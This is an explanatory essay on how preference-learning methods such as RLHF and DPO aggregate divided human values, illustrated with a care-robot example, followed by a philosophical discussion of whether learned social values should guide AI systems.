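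## When people are not like-minded

Suppose repeated questions have shown that a town has two lasting camps and that nobody wavers. The larger camp, 60 percent of the town, has weights of (1.8, 0.2), so its members care nine times as much about the patient's wishes as about her protection. The other 40 percent have weights of (0.2, 1.8). The care robot's three plans are then worth:

| Plan | Larger camp (60%) | Smaller camp (40%) | Average over the town |
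|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Wishes-first | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1.90 |
| Safety-first | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.10 |

A majority vote picks wishes-first. Averaging everyone's weights gives (1.16, 0.84), which favours the balanced plan, nobody's first choice. Under the uniform mixture, the robot imitates a resident picked at random. If it picks a new one each day, it follows wishes-first on 60 percent of days and safety-first on the rest. The larger camp then averages 1.9 a day and the smaller camp 1.1, so both would rather have the balanced plan every day.

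If people were like-minded, we could judge which method came closest to being right by comparing the results with their underlying weights. Here, as in the evenly divided town described earlier, we can't use the average to judge the methods in this way.

### A good fit to the wrong model

A researcher who didn't know about the camps might fit the like-minded model to the town's first choices, using the method for single-state problems and assuming bell-curve deviations with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher would then have to use the model to explain why nobody chooses the balanced plan.

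Even if the underlying weights were (0, 0), about 6 percent of people would choose the balanced plan by chance. To lower that share, the researcher has to move the centre away from positive, roughly equal weights. Moving it towards a high weight on one feature and a low weight on the other doesn't work, because almost everyone would then choose the same plan. That leaves only large negative weights on both features. With underlying weights of (−1.8, −2.2), for example, 60 percent of people would choose wishes-first, 40 percent would choose safety-first and about one person in ten thousand would choose the balanced plan. More negative weights fit even better, so there is no best estimate, and the algorithm would keep lowering the weights until it was stopped.

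With these weights the robot picks wishes-first, as a majority vote would, so the weights seem fine at first. But suppose the robot can also choose a fourth plan that scores −1 on both features, such as restraining the patient so roughly that she gets hurt. The fitted weights give this plan a value of 4.0, higher than any other, even though everyone in the town values it at −2.

Asking people to compare plans in pairs doesn't reveal the error either. In each pair, 60 percent of the town prefers the plan the larger camp prefers. A like-minded society with underlying weights of about (0.18, −0.18) would give the same three results to within half a percentage point, so a researcher would conclude that people slightly dislike protecting patients from harm. Using both kinds of data together would expose the mistake, because about 6 percent of the like-minded society would put the balanced plan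 first.

### One reward function for everyone

Reward modelling from human feedback, the standard method for training language models, is a form of pooled learning. It therefore assumes that everyone has the same weights and that all disagreement is momentary inconsistency, which is a stronger assumption than the like-minded model makes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* calls this the preference homogeneity assumption.

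In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that when the assumption is false, this method ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, which scores an answer by how often a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, strengthened this result by showing that the fitted rewards are the ones whose predicted average win rates match the observed ones, apart from a small correction for the penalty that keeps rewards from growing too large. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function, produces the same ranking.

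Suppose people in the divided town now answer with the randomness of the Bradley-Terry formula. Pooling their answers gives:

| Comparison | Larger camp | Smaller camp | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes-first over balanced | 82% | 8% | 52.1% |
| Wishes-first over safety-first | 98% | 2% | 59.6% |
| Balanced over safety-first | 92% | 18% | 62.7% |

If developers show every pair equally often, wishes-first wins 55.9 percent of its comparisons, the balanced plan 55.3 percent and safety-first 38.8 percent. The fitted weights are about (0.53, 0.34), which rank wishes-first just above the balanced plan, although the balanced plan has the higher average reward. These weights are less than half the size of the town's average weights because the camps' opposing answers partly cancel out. The robot would therefore assign much less importance to the choice than anyone in the town does.

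The result also depends on which plans the developers show. If safety-first made up more than about 40 percent of the plans shown, instead of a third, the balanced plan would come first, because it does better against safety-first than wishes-first does. This would happen without any change in people's values, and collecting more answers wouldn't prevent it.

Procaccia and colleagues studied a common cause of this, near-copies of the same answer in a dataset. If a developer added a reworded version of safety-first to the robot's three plans, half the plans shown would be safety-first, and the balanced plan would win. They prove that the standard method is sensitive to such copies and propose a version that gives less weight to answers that resemble others. In this town, the new version would rank wishes-first highest again. That makes the robot's choice more stable, but wishes-first still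 isn't the plan with the highest average reward.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys in the United States, estimated how much different groups valued each answer, and calculated the Borda ranking of the answers. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20 percent) and the top answer for 136. In half of the 306 cases, it was enough to shift less than 23 percent of the appearances from some answers to others.

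Pooling sometimes rejects a compromise and sometimes favours one. In the care home example, it narrowly rejects the compromise, which has the highest average reward. The same paper gives an example in which pooling favours a compromise with the lowest average reward. A third of users strongly prefer long summaries (worth 4 to them, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third have the reverse preferences, and the rest slightly prefer medium summaries (1 against 0 for the others). Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries win about 50.3 percent of their comparisons with either of the others, so DPO ranks them first.

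### Why single answers don't reveal the average

These comparisons take the average reward as the standard, and there is an argument for doing so even when people have different values. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of people's rewards ranks options the same way for every set of reward functions that fits the comparisons. Giving people unequal weights would need a justification, so the plain average is the natural choice.

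As the earlier example of plans A and B showed, one answer per person isn't generally enough to find this average, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as people care more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give an example in *The Sign Estimator*. Suppose 70 percent of people value an option at 1 point more than the alternative, and the other 30 percent value it at M points less. People choose the option about 51 percent of the time whether M is 10 or 1,000, so pooled learning favours it either way. But on average the option is worth 2.3 points less than the alternative when M is 10, and about 299 points less when M is 1,000.

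Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such errors. For any error size, there are two people and two options for which the learned rewards differ from the average by at least that much, even with unlimited answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the impossibility result to any formula in which choice probabilities change smoothly with rewards.

The choice of method can still limit how much average reward is lost. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures methods by their distortion, the factor by which the best achievable average reward can exceed what the method achieves. The lowest possible distortion is about half of β, the parameter for how reliably people choose what they value more. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this minimum. It trains a model to produce a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head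 comparisons. Standard reward modelling does worse, and its distortion has no upper limit if the pairs of answers people compare aren't drawn independently. More reliable choosers make the problem harder because, when people almost always pick the answer they value more, their choices reveal little about how much more they value it.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues also show whom pooled learning favours. If the differences between the features of the options follow a bell curve, the fitted weights point in the same direction as

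E[v(w_i) w_i]

where v(w_i) is the average variance of person i's answers. People who answer unpredictably count for more, and those who care strongly, and so answer predictably, count for less.

This bias would not affect the divided town, because both camps care equally strongly. In another town, half the people have weights (3, 1) on wishes and protection, and half have weights (1, 1.5). The average is (2, 1.25), which gives wishes 1.6 times the weight of protection, so the wishes-first plan has the highest average reward. But members of the second half care less strongly, and pooled learning gives each of them about 1.5 times as much influence as a member of the first half. The fitted weight on wishes is then only about 1.4 times the weight on protection, so the robot chooses the balanced plan.

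The sign estimator avoids the mistake by ignoring the size of each majority. Standard reward modelling fits rewards to the percentage of people who prefer each option. The sign estimator selects rewards that agree with as many individual answers as possible, so it ranks the majority's choice higher in every pair if possible. In the second town, about 52 percent of answers favour wishes-first over the balanced plan, so the estimator correctly ranks wishes-first higher.

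This works if deviations are symmetric, meaning that each deviation from the average is as common as its opposite. A majority then prefers whichever option has the higher average reward. Aouad and colleagues show that this holds even if people also waver. The method therefore suits a like-minded society whose deviations follow a bell curve, as well as a society split into two equally large camps.

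The original divided town fails the condition, because 60 percent of people deviate by (0.64, −0.64) and 40 percent by (−0.96, 0.96). The sign estimator ranks wishes-first above the balanced plan there because 52.1 percent of people prefer it, so it makes the same mistake as pooled learning. In the example with M, it would also pick the option that 30 percent of people hate. The estimator corrects one bias, and a developer can't use anonymous single answers to check whether the symmetry it needs holds.

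The estimator nevertheless did better than standard reward modelling when Aouad and colleagues tested it in a simulation that didn't assume symmetry, using simulated people modelled on real users. The angle between the learned weights and the true average was 41 degrees, compared with 63 for standard reward modelling, and the learned rewards disagreed with the population's average preference on 8 percent of comparisons, compared with 12 percent. The estimator recovers only the direction of the average weights, which is enough to rank plans but not to tell how much better one plan is than another. When reward is a weighted sum, the estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

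### Asking for more than one answer

Developers can also collect better data by asking each person to make the same comparison more than once. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many repetitions per person are needed to rank options by average reward.

Estimating each person's reward gap from their answers and averaging the estimates works badly if one forces every estimate into the range of gaps known to be possible. Someone whose true gap is at the top of the range can be underestimated by chance but never overestimated, so the errors don't cancel. With this method, detecting a difference in average reward half as large takes about four times as many repeats from each person.

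Aiyer and Shao found a correction that needs far fewer. If someone chooses the first option W times out of d, they estimate the gap as

(1/β)(H_W − H_{d−W}), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k

and H₀ = 0. If the person chooses the first option with probability p, the estimate averages out at

(1/β) Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k, summed from k = 1 to d

The true gap is the same sum with infinitely many terms. The missing terms shrink exponentially, so detecting a difference half as large takes only a roughly constant number of extra repeats. The paper also proves that no method can do fundamentally better.

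In the divided town, the larger camp values wishes-first 1.5 points more than the balanced plan, and the smaller camp values it 2.5 points less, so the average gap is −0.1. With one answer per person, the formula gives an average of +0.04, which wrongly favours wishes-first. The average is still slightly positive with nine answers per person and becomes negative with ten. At ten answers, the margin is so small that detecting it would take hundreds of thousands of people, but with many more answers per person, a few thousand people would be enough.

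Few datasets look like this. Aiyer and Shao report that LM Arena, a website where people compare language models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, fewer than three per user. They also give a randomized method that asks most people for only a few answers and a few people for many, so the average number of answers per person doesn't grow as the differences get smaller. All these methods assume that each repeat is a fresh judgement, which is doubtful if people remember their earlier answers.

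Another possibility is to ask different kinds of people the same question. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* considers panels with one member from each type of user. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that a person prefers A to B are e raised to that person's reward gap. When everyone on the panel agrees, these odds multiply, so the odds that they agree on A rather than B are

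e^(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …)

where Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the panel members' gaps. Unanimous verdicts therefore reveal the sum of the gaps, and hence the average, even if each person answers only once.

A panel of three people from the larger camp and two from the smaller would represent the divided town. The sum of their gaps is 3 × 1.5 − 2 × 2.5 = −0.5, so unanimous panels correctly favor the balanced plan, choosing it about 62 percent of the time. But only about one panel in 120 is unanimous. The paper proves that, with more than three types of user, any direct method of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every question on which the panel disagrees. It suggests learning a reward function for each type and averaging those instead.

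The difference can be modest in practice. In one experiment, a language model was trained on data from simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length answers. Using unanimous panels instead of pooled answers raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent, and that of a model trained directly on the comparisons from 67.4 to 71.7 percent.

### Several centres

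Even a perfect estimate of the average gives the robot a plan that nobody in the divided town would choose. Liu and colleagues argue that the main statistical challenge is deciding what to estimate, such as an average, a reward function for each group, or one for each person.

A mixture model assumes that each person belongs to one of several groups, each with its own centre. The fitting algorithm usually alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best explain their answers and recalculating each group's weights from its members. For the divided town, it should find centres at (1.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.8) if people answer enough questions to show which group they belong to. Once a patient's group is known, a robot can choose a plan worth 3.5 to her, whichever group it is.

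A hierarchical model goes further and gives everyone their own weights, but uses the rest of the population to fill in what it doesn't know about them. Suppose researchers have a noisy measurement x of one of a patient's weights, with error variance s², and the weight varies across the town with mean m and variance σ². If both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

λx + (1 − λ)m, where λ = σ²/(σ² + s²)

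When the robot has little information about a patient, λ is close to 0 and the robot treats her as average. As it learns more about her, λ approaches 1 and the robot relies almost entirely on her own answers.

This works well when people cluster around the mean. In the divided town, nobody is near the mean, but a model with a single bell curve still pulls everyone's estimated weights towards it. Each weight has a variance of about 0.61 across the town, so if the measurement error has a variance of 2.4, λ is about 0.2. Suppose the measurements of two patients, one from each camp, happen to be exactly right. The robot estimates the first patient's weights at (1.29, 0.71) and gives her the wishes-first plan she wants. It estimates the second patient's weights at (0.96, 1.04) and gives her the balanced plan, although she wants safety-first. She needs better data than the first patient to get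 the plan she wants, because her camp is smaller and the mean is further from her.

A model with two centres works better for her. The same measurement raises the probability that she belongs to the smaller camp from 40 to 66 percent, and safety-first then has the highest expected reward. So the shape researchers assume for the population affects their conclusions most when they have little information about a person.

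Estimating several centres takes more data than estimating one, and developers lose the single standard that Noothigattu and colleagues wanted for judging policies. The robot can be right or wrong about the values of a group or a patient, but not about those of the town as a whole. And if the care home needs one rule for everybody, such as whether to lock the garden door at night, someone still has to decide how to combine the two centres.

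### Shared meanings, different weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take a middle position in the two studies mentioned earlier. In their model, a society shares one set of features, because people mostly agree on what each value means, but each group gives those features its own weights.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* calls the shared features a grounding and evaluates a description of society by its coherence, representativeness and conciseness. Coherence is how well the grounding matches people's judgements about each value separately. Representativeness is how often a group's weights predict its members' choices. Conciseness is how often the two most similar groups disagree, and favouring higher conciseness discourages unnecessary groups.

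In the divided town, a single set of positive weights can match at most 60 percent of people's preferences between pairs of plans. It reaches 60 percent by matching all of the larger camp's preferences and none of the smaller camp's. Two sets of weights match all the preferences in both camps.

The algorithm first tries to make the grounding as coherent as possible. Subject to that, it alternates between assigning people to groups and adjusting each group's weights. Because this can get stuck, an outer loop keeps a collection of solutions, occasionally adds or removes a group at random, and retains the changes that help.

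The researchers tested it on 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. With one group for everyone, the learned weights predicted 80.7 percent of choices, and with three groups they predicted 84.5 percent:

| Group | Travellers | Main weights | Unusually common trip |
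|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | about 262 | comfort 0.92 | none |
| Time | about 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | business (23%, against 9% overall) |
| Cost | about 38 | cost 0.89 | shopping (16%, against 8% overall) |

The algorithm had no information about why people were travelling, so the concentration of business travellers in the time group suggests that it found a real pattern. Some of the improvement in fit would have appeared anyway, since adding groups nearly always improves fit. We can also learn little about the travellers from the number of groups, because the algorithm always used as many as the researchers allowed, and two groups did better than three on the researchers' own combined score.

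Apparent differences in people's values could also partly reflect their circumstances. A business traveller who pays for speed on a work trip may look for the cheapest ticket on Saturday. Similarly, the care robot might put a patient in the safety camp because of a passing mood after a fall.

In this study, the researchers set the shared meanings themselves, using rules to generate judgements about time, cost and comfort instead of asking the travellers. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28 percent of cases where those two features conflicted, they left the algorithm to determine which route was more comfortable. With a single group, the algorithm put almost all the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that it had learned a definition of "comfort" that helped predict people's choices. If so, the definition of a supposedly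 shared value included part of what people disagreed about.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to sequences of decisions and learns a policy for each group. The algorithm starts with a fixed set of comparisons. It then runs its current policies and regularly has some of the people compare the resulting courses of action. It uses these comparisons to revise the meanings, the weights and the groups, and then improves the policies.

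The new questions made a large difference in two simulated worlds. In one, 15 artificial firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The new method represented 96.8 percent of their preferences, compared with 91.5 percent for the earlier method, which used only the fixed comparisons. But a reward function that predicts most comparisons correctly can still produce poor policies. The policies based on the fixed comparisons were useless. At worst they fell about 47 points short of the best achievable reward, compared with 0.2 points for the new method.

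The second world had 28 simulated drivers with 14 different sets of weights over safety, comfort and reaching their destination. The algorithm sorted them into four to six groups and represented 90.8 percent of their preferences. The shared definition of comfort it learned matched only about 75 percent of the drivers' judgements, even though all the simulated drivers defined comfort the same way. Real people who disagreed about what comfort means would be harder to model, and the approach would have to average over their definitions, just as pooled learning averages over their weights.

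### No common scale

Averaging rewards across the divided town assumes that a point of reward means the same for everyone. Both camps' weights add up to 2, but multiplying the larger camp's weights by 1.2 would give wishes-first the highest average reward, and multiplying the smaller camp's weights by 3 instead would make safety-first the highest. As with the earlier weights of (2, 1) and (20, 10), neither change would affect the choices of people who always pick what they value most.

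Alamdari and colleagues give this as their main reason for not adding up rewards. Using noisy answers doesn't solve the problem, because it would give more influence to people who answer consistently, as in the Moral Machine voting system.

Alamdari and colleagues let people vote on policies instead. Each person ranks every possible policy by their own rewards, and multiplying those rewards by a positive number doesn't change the ranking. Ranking is difficult because a robot that can mix actions at random has infinitely many possible policies. The researchers represent each policy as a point whose coordinates show how often the robot takes each action in each state. Together the points form a solid with flat faces. A policy's rank for a given person is the share of the solid's volume containing policies that person likes less.

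For the care robot the solid is just a triangle. Each corner is one of the plans, and the points in between are mixtures. The shares can be worked out from areas:

| Policy | Policies it beats, larger camp | Policies it beats, smaller camp | Average over the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced every day | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Wishes-first every day | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Safety-first every day | 0% | 100% | 40% |
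| Uniform mixture | 57.6% | 25.6% | 44.8% |

Voting rules can choose different policies from these numbers. The Borda count picks the policy with the highest average, here the balanced plan, but would switch to wishes-first if the larger camp grew beyond 62.5 percent of the town. Plurality picks wishes-first. The result of approval voting depends on how demanding people are. If they approve of any policy that beats at least 60 percent of the others, everyone approves of the balanced plan. If they insist on 90 percent, no policy can satisfy both camps, and the larger camp's choice wins.

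The proportional veto rule, under which x percent of people can veto x percent of policies, rules out more. A policy survives only if the larger camp prefers it to at least 60 percent of the others and the smaller camp prefers it to at least 40 percent, so the larger camp has more influence but not total control. The smaller camp would veto wishes-first, and both camps would veto the uniform mixture. The balanced plan survives, as do some mixtures that use it on most days, with wishes-first on up to one day in five or safety-first on up to one day in fifty.

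Quantile fairness ranks the policies for each person and selects the one whose lowest rank is highest, which is again the balanced plan. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for any number of people and any level of disagreement, there is a policy that everyone prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of all policies. With one state and three actions, the guarantee is 44 percent.

They tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at a time to prevent accidents. Each person cared about certain warehouses, and people's rewards had different scales. In the version with five people, one per warehouse, adding up rewards almost ignored one person. This rule scored 0.44 on the Gini index, where 0 means everyone does equally well. Helping the worst-off person first scored 0.29, since it also relies on a common scale to identify who is worst off. Quantile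 fairness and the Borda count both scored 0.02. Plurality served one person perfectly and ignored nearly everyone else, because in a complicated problem hardly any two people have exactly the same favourite policy.

Some rules are also much harder to compute than others. Finding the plurality winner, even approximately, is intractable in the worst case. Quantile fairness needs only good estimates of volumes, which the researchers obtained by sampling 500,000 random policies. They assume throughout that the system already has each person's reward function, up to its scale.

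Voting over policies leaves no way to call a policy mistaken, and it also ignores how much people care. Even if keeping patients safe mattered a hundred times more to the smaller camp, and everyone knew it, the robot would act the same way.

Some choice of scale remains, because the shares of volume depend on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the designer enters safety-first twice, as "keep her in her room" and "keep her in the lounge", and both get the same scores. The triangle becomes a solid with four corners, two of them safety-first. The balanced plan now beats only 39 percent of policies by the smaller camp's values, but 86 percent by the larger camp's. To even this out, quantile fairness would have the robot keep the patient indoors on about one day in four, although nobody's values have changed and the robot can't do anything new.

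## Whether shared values should guide an AI system

Even if the people of a town are like-minded and researchers have learned the underlying weights exactly, it doesn't follow that the care robot should act on them. Noothigattu and colleagues offer their method as a way to align a system with the values of society, but say little about why those values should guide it. One could argue in their favor that the underlying weights leave out individual quirks, give no single person control over the robot, and express what people already accept.

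Leaving out quirks makes sense when one rule has to cover everybody, such as a rule about locking the garden door at night. It makes less sense for the patient's own walk, because she is the one taking the risk. She cares more about her independence than most people do, which is a quirk in the model's terms, so a robot that followed the town's weights would go with her even if she objected.

Pooling the data doesn't reduce the developers' power over the robot. They choose which features to score, whom to observe and how to put different people's weights on one scale. No resident would control the robot, since each person barely moves the average of a large town. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), AI companies write the policies that their models learn to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried democratic deliberation about values, but neither has fully incorporated the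 results into its models.

People may not accept the underlying weights, either. In the care-home society described earlier, only 22 percent choose the plan that ranks highest under those weights. Even people who share a value may not want a machine to enforce it. Everyone in a town might agree that patients should eat less sugar and still object to a robot taking sugary food away from them.

### A society that shares a wrong value

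A more serious problem is that people can share a value and be wrong. Suppose the free people in a slaveholding society give a weight of 1 to the owners' profits and 0.2 to the freedom of the enslaved, with small random deviations. They are like-minded, and a system that learned their values perfectly would help catch runaways. Noothigattu and colleagues warned about teachers like these, whose values don't centre on a reasonable moral system. They also urged care in choosing applications, and in 2021 they thought aligning a system with a whole society's values was far off.

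One could object that the enslaved reject these values, which look shared only because researchers left the enslaved out. But including them would make abolition depend on their share of the people observed, and whether one person may own another shouldn't depend on that. Suppose the enslaved give profits no weight and freedom a weight of 3. Keeping slavery scores 1 on profits and 0 on freedom, and abolition scores 0 and 1. If the enslaved make up 20 percent of the people observed, the average weights are 0.80 on profits and 0.76 on freedom, so the system keeps slavery. If they make up 25 percent, the averages are 0.75 and 0.90, so the system abolishes it.

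Inverse reinforcement learning would also struggle to learn what enslaved people value. Since the like-minded model assumes everyone faces the same consequences, a woman who works in the fields only to avoid being whipped would seem to care about the harvest, unless the researchers accounted for the threat.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that facts about what people do or believe don't settle what they ought to do, because people can be mistaken. A system therefore can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices.

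### Hare and Singer against Rawls

Philosophers made much the same objection to Rawls, who tested principles of justice against considered judgements that he expected his readers to share. Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* describes R. M. Hare's complaint that if Rawls found "a cosy unanimity" between his judgements and many other people's, they would all congratulate themselves on having found the truth. Hare thought the only theories we can check against people's moral judgements are anthropological ones about what people think they ought to do.

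Peter Singer argued that if considered judgements are the test of a moral theory, two societies with different judgements could have different valid theories. He also asked why anyone should trust these judgements, which might come from discarded religions or from customs that a group once needed to survive.

By Hare's standard, a learned reward function is anthropology, a description of what people value. It may be a very good description, since it could predict what a town would say about plans nobody has proposed yet. But the prediction that most people there would return the runaway is not a reason to return her.

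In his book on the linguistic analogy, Mikhail replies to Hare that describing people's moral sense and justifying its verdicts are separate tasks. A theory can correctly identify the principles behind people's judgements without showing that the principles are right, much as a linguist can describe a dialect without recommending it. This is a good defence of moral grammar as a science, but it also means that even a complete and well-confirmed moral grammar wouldn't show that a robot should obey it.

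In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil (1976) defends Rawls more directly, arguing that we must appeal to moral consensus at some point. Hare thought that an argument could begin from agreement about facts, logic and people's interests, and that moral agreement should come only at the end. It's hard to see how such an argument would persuade a slaveholder who accepts all the facts but doesn't care about the interests of the enslaved. O'Neil therefore seems right that moral arguments need some moral starting point, which is a reason to begin with shared judgements but not to leave them unrevised.

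### Revising a learned function

Rawls's method, reflective equilibrium, is to find principles that would explain people's considered judgements, then adjust both the principles and the judgements until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes two versions. Narrow reflective equilibrium only smooths out irregularities in the judgements people started with, which is roughly what fitting a reward function to a town's behaviour does. Wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, also takes into account rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields. Rawls treats even firm convictions, such as opposition to racial discrimination, as only provisionally fixed.

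Suppose the society whose learned weights are 0.4 on old people's wishes and 1 on their protection also gives young people's wishes a weight of 1. A learned function would reproduce this difference between old and young, whereas reflective equilibrium requires a principle that explains it. The greater danger of falls for old people doesn't explain it, because the robot already counts that danger under protection from harm. Old people may know less well what they want, but this would support the lower weight only if people had grounds for believing it that didn't depend on already discounting old people's wishes.

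If no explanation holds up, the society could raise the weight on old people's wishes to 1, and the robot would switch from safety-first to the balanced plan. But lowering the weight on young people's wishes to 0.4 and keeping everyone indoors would be just as consistent. To choose, people would have to hear the arguments, including those of the people who would have to stay indoors, and then decide which judgement they trust more.

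More data can't replace reflective equilibrium, in which one well-chosen case can change everybody's mind. If we instead average a million people's judgements, one new judgement counts for only a millionth of the result.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the method to language models. People's rankings of a model's answers would count as considered judgements only after developers had filtered them for quality, consistency and bias. Developers would also have to revise their written principles in light of those judgements, which they don't do when they treat the principles as fixed.

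If a society starts from terrible convictions, reflection may not correct them. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that reflective equilibrium might be no more than "a reshuffling of moral prejudices". Defenders reply that someone who has considered all the relevant arguments usually has a more credible view than someone who hasn't. That seems right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which the order and framing of cases influenced even professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

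### Dissenters and teachers

An abolitionist in the slaveholding society may have thought about slavery more carefully than anyone around her. The algorithm treats her only as an outlier, like the lone nurse described earlier, so a system that acts on the centre would almost completely ignore her views.

An abolitionist in a slave-owning society is an outlier, but so is a sadist, and few people would want the robot to learn from the sadist. Rarity is therefore a poor guide to which views deserve attention. Rawls's conditions for considered judgements work better because they concern how people reached a view, not what the view is. They would exclude slave owners as judges of slavery, since owners profit from it, and include the abolitionist. But they would also include people who own no slaves, grew up with slavery, and calmly and confidently believe, wrongly, that it is acceptable.

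Treating dissent as noise can also reduce the amount of dissent. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls this kind of danger "alignment-induced consensus". Suppose everyone in a town takes advice from the robot, and each year their own weights move a fifth of the way towards the robot's. After five years, people's deviations from the robot's weights would be about a third of their original size. A new survey would show a much more like-minded town, and the developers might think this confirmed their assumption. If the original centre gave too little weight to old people's wishes, nearly everyone would now undervalue them.

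Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to measure how pooling preferences affects minorities. They simulated three groups of 20 raters, who preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. A single reward function agreed with the best-served group 56 percent of the time and the worst-served group 40 percent of the time, while separate functions agreed with their own groups 64 to 73 percent of the time. The researchers blame the dominance of the majority, but no group was a majority. The single function was also right only 47 percent of the time overall, which is worse than chance. The study shows that one function can serve conflicting groups badly, but it is weak evidence about minorities.

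Somebody also has to decide who belongs to the society. The care home's decisions affect its patients, their families, the staff and the taxpayers who fund it. Patients with severe dementia have the most at stake and may be the least able to demonstrate what they value. LaCroix describes a similar problem in predictive policing, where systems learn from biased arrest records produced by the police, and the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct them.

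Treating each country as its own society still leaves problems. Gabriel points out that some countries' shared principles are oppressive, that groups with decent but different values still come into conflict, and that AI may be hard to divide along national lines.

Even a well-chosen group of teachers can change its mind. Suppose everyone who gave old people's wishes a weight of 0.4 raises it to 1 overnight. A robot that averages the last ten years of data would keep patients indoors for almost four and a half more years. A robot that uses only the last year would switch after a little over five months, but it would also start keeping patients indoors if a widely reported fall led people who normally give wishes a weight of 1 to drop it to 0.4 for eight months. A robot can't tell reform from panic by averaging over a longer or shorter period, so someone has to examine why people's values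 changed.

### Fair procedures

Gabriel calls the problem of alignment "political not metaphysical" and looks for principles that people with different values could all consider fair, rather than one correct set of values. He argues that even if somebody discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reason wouldn't convince everyone of it, and building it into powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. People might already endorse some fair principles for different reasons, as many cultures endorse human rights. They could also ask what principles they would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society, or they could vote after public discussion.

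People don't have to be like-minded to agree in this way. The patient and her daughter may never agree on how much safety matters, but they might agree that a patient should decide about her own walks as long as she understands the risks, and that her family should decide once she no longer does. The patient could accept this rule because she values independence, and her daughter because it protects her mother when she most needs it.

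In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with whatever principles fair processes produce. They reject the common aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless", partly because it gives too little guidance when a system affects several parties. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov reach a related conclusion in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). They examine crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think the system's answers are correct, or enough political legitimacy to act on them.

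A fair process involves more than consulting people once. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system that recommends applicants from each group at the same rate. Applicants could still complain if they had no way to correct its results, or if its developers had shut disabled people out. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) proposes also giving people a say over the categories a system uses. The patients could then challenge how the robot scores "respect for wishes" and how much weight it gives that score.

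People can also approve of an unfair procedure. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines an authority as legitimate if people recognize it as proper, and distinguishes this from moral correctness. The free citizens of a slaveholding society might well regard their legislature as legitimate in this sense. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using law to guide AI systems, since legal processes can determine whether an act is lawful even when people disagree about whether it is moral. It says those processes are politically legitimate at least in democracies governed by the rule of law, a condition that matters because slavery was legal in many places.

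Even procedures depend on some shared values. Gabriel's approach begins with the conviction that people are free and equal, which the slaveholding society denies. Agreement on principles can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially over what the principles meant and how to apply them.

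People also need a shared idea of how to weigh competing claims. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's approach, argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. It uses Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients want the robot at three o'clock and one has twice as strong a claim, a lottery could give that patient a two-in-three chance. But somebody has to judge how strong the claims are, and the patients may disagree about that too.

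Still, people can agree on a procedure without sharing a reward function. In the care home, they would need to agree on who has a say, which decisions belong to the patient alone, how to appeal and when to reopen the rules. Gabriel also wants the process to be able to handle widespread moral error. Here an appeal has an advantage over averaging people's reward functions, because a nurse who thinks everyone else undervalues old people's wishes can explain why, and the others have to answer her.
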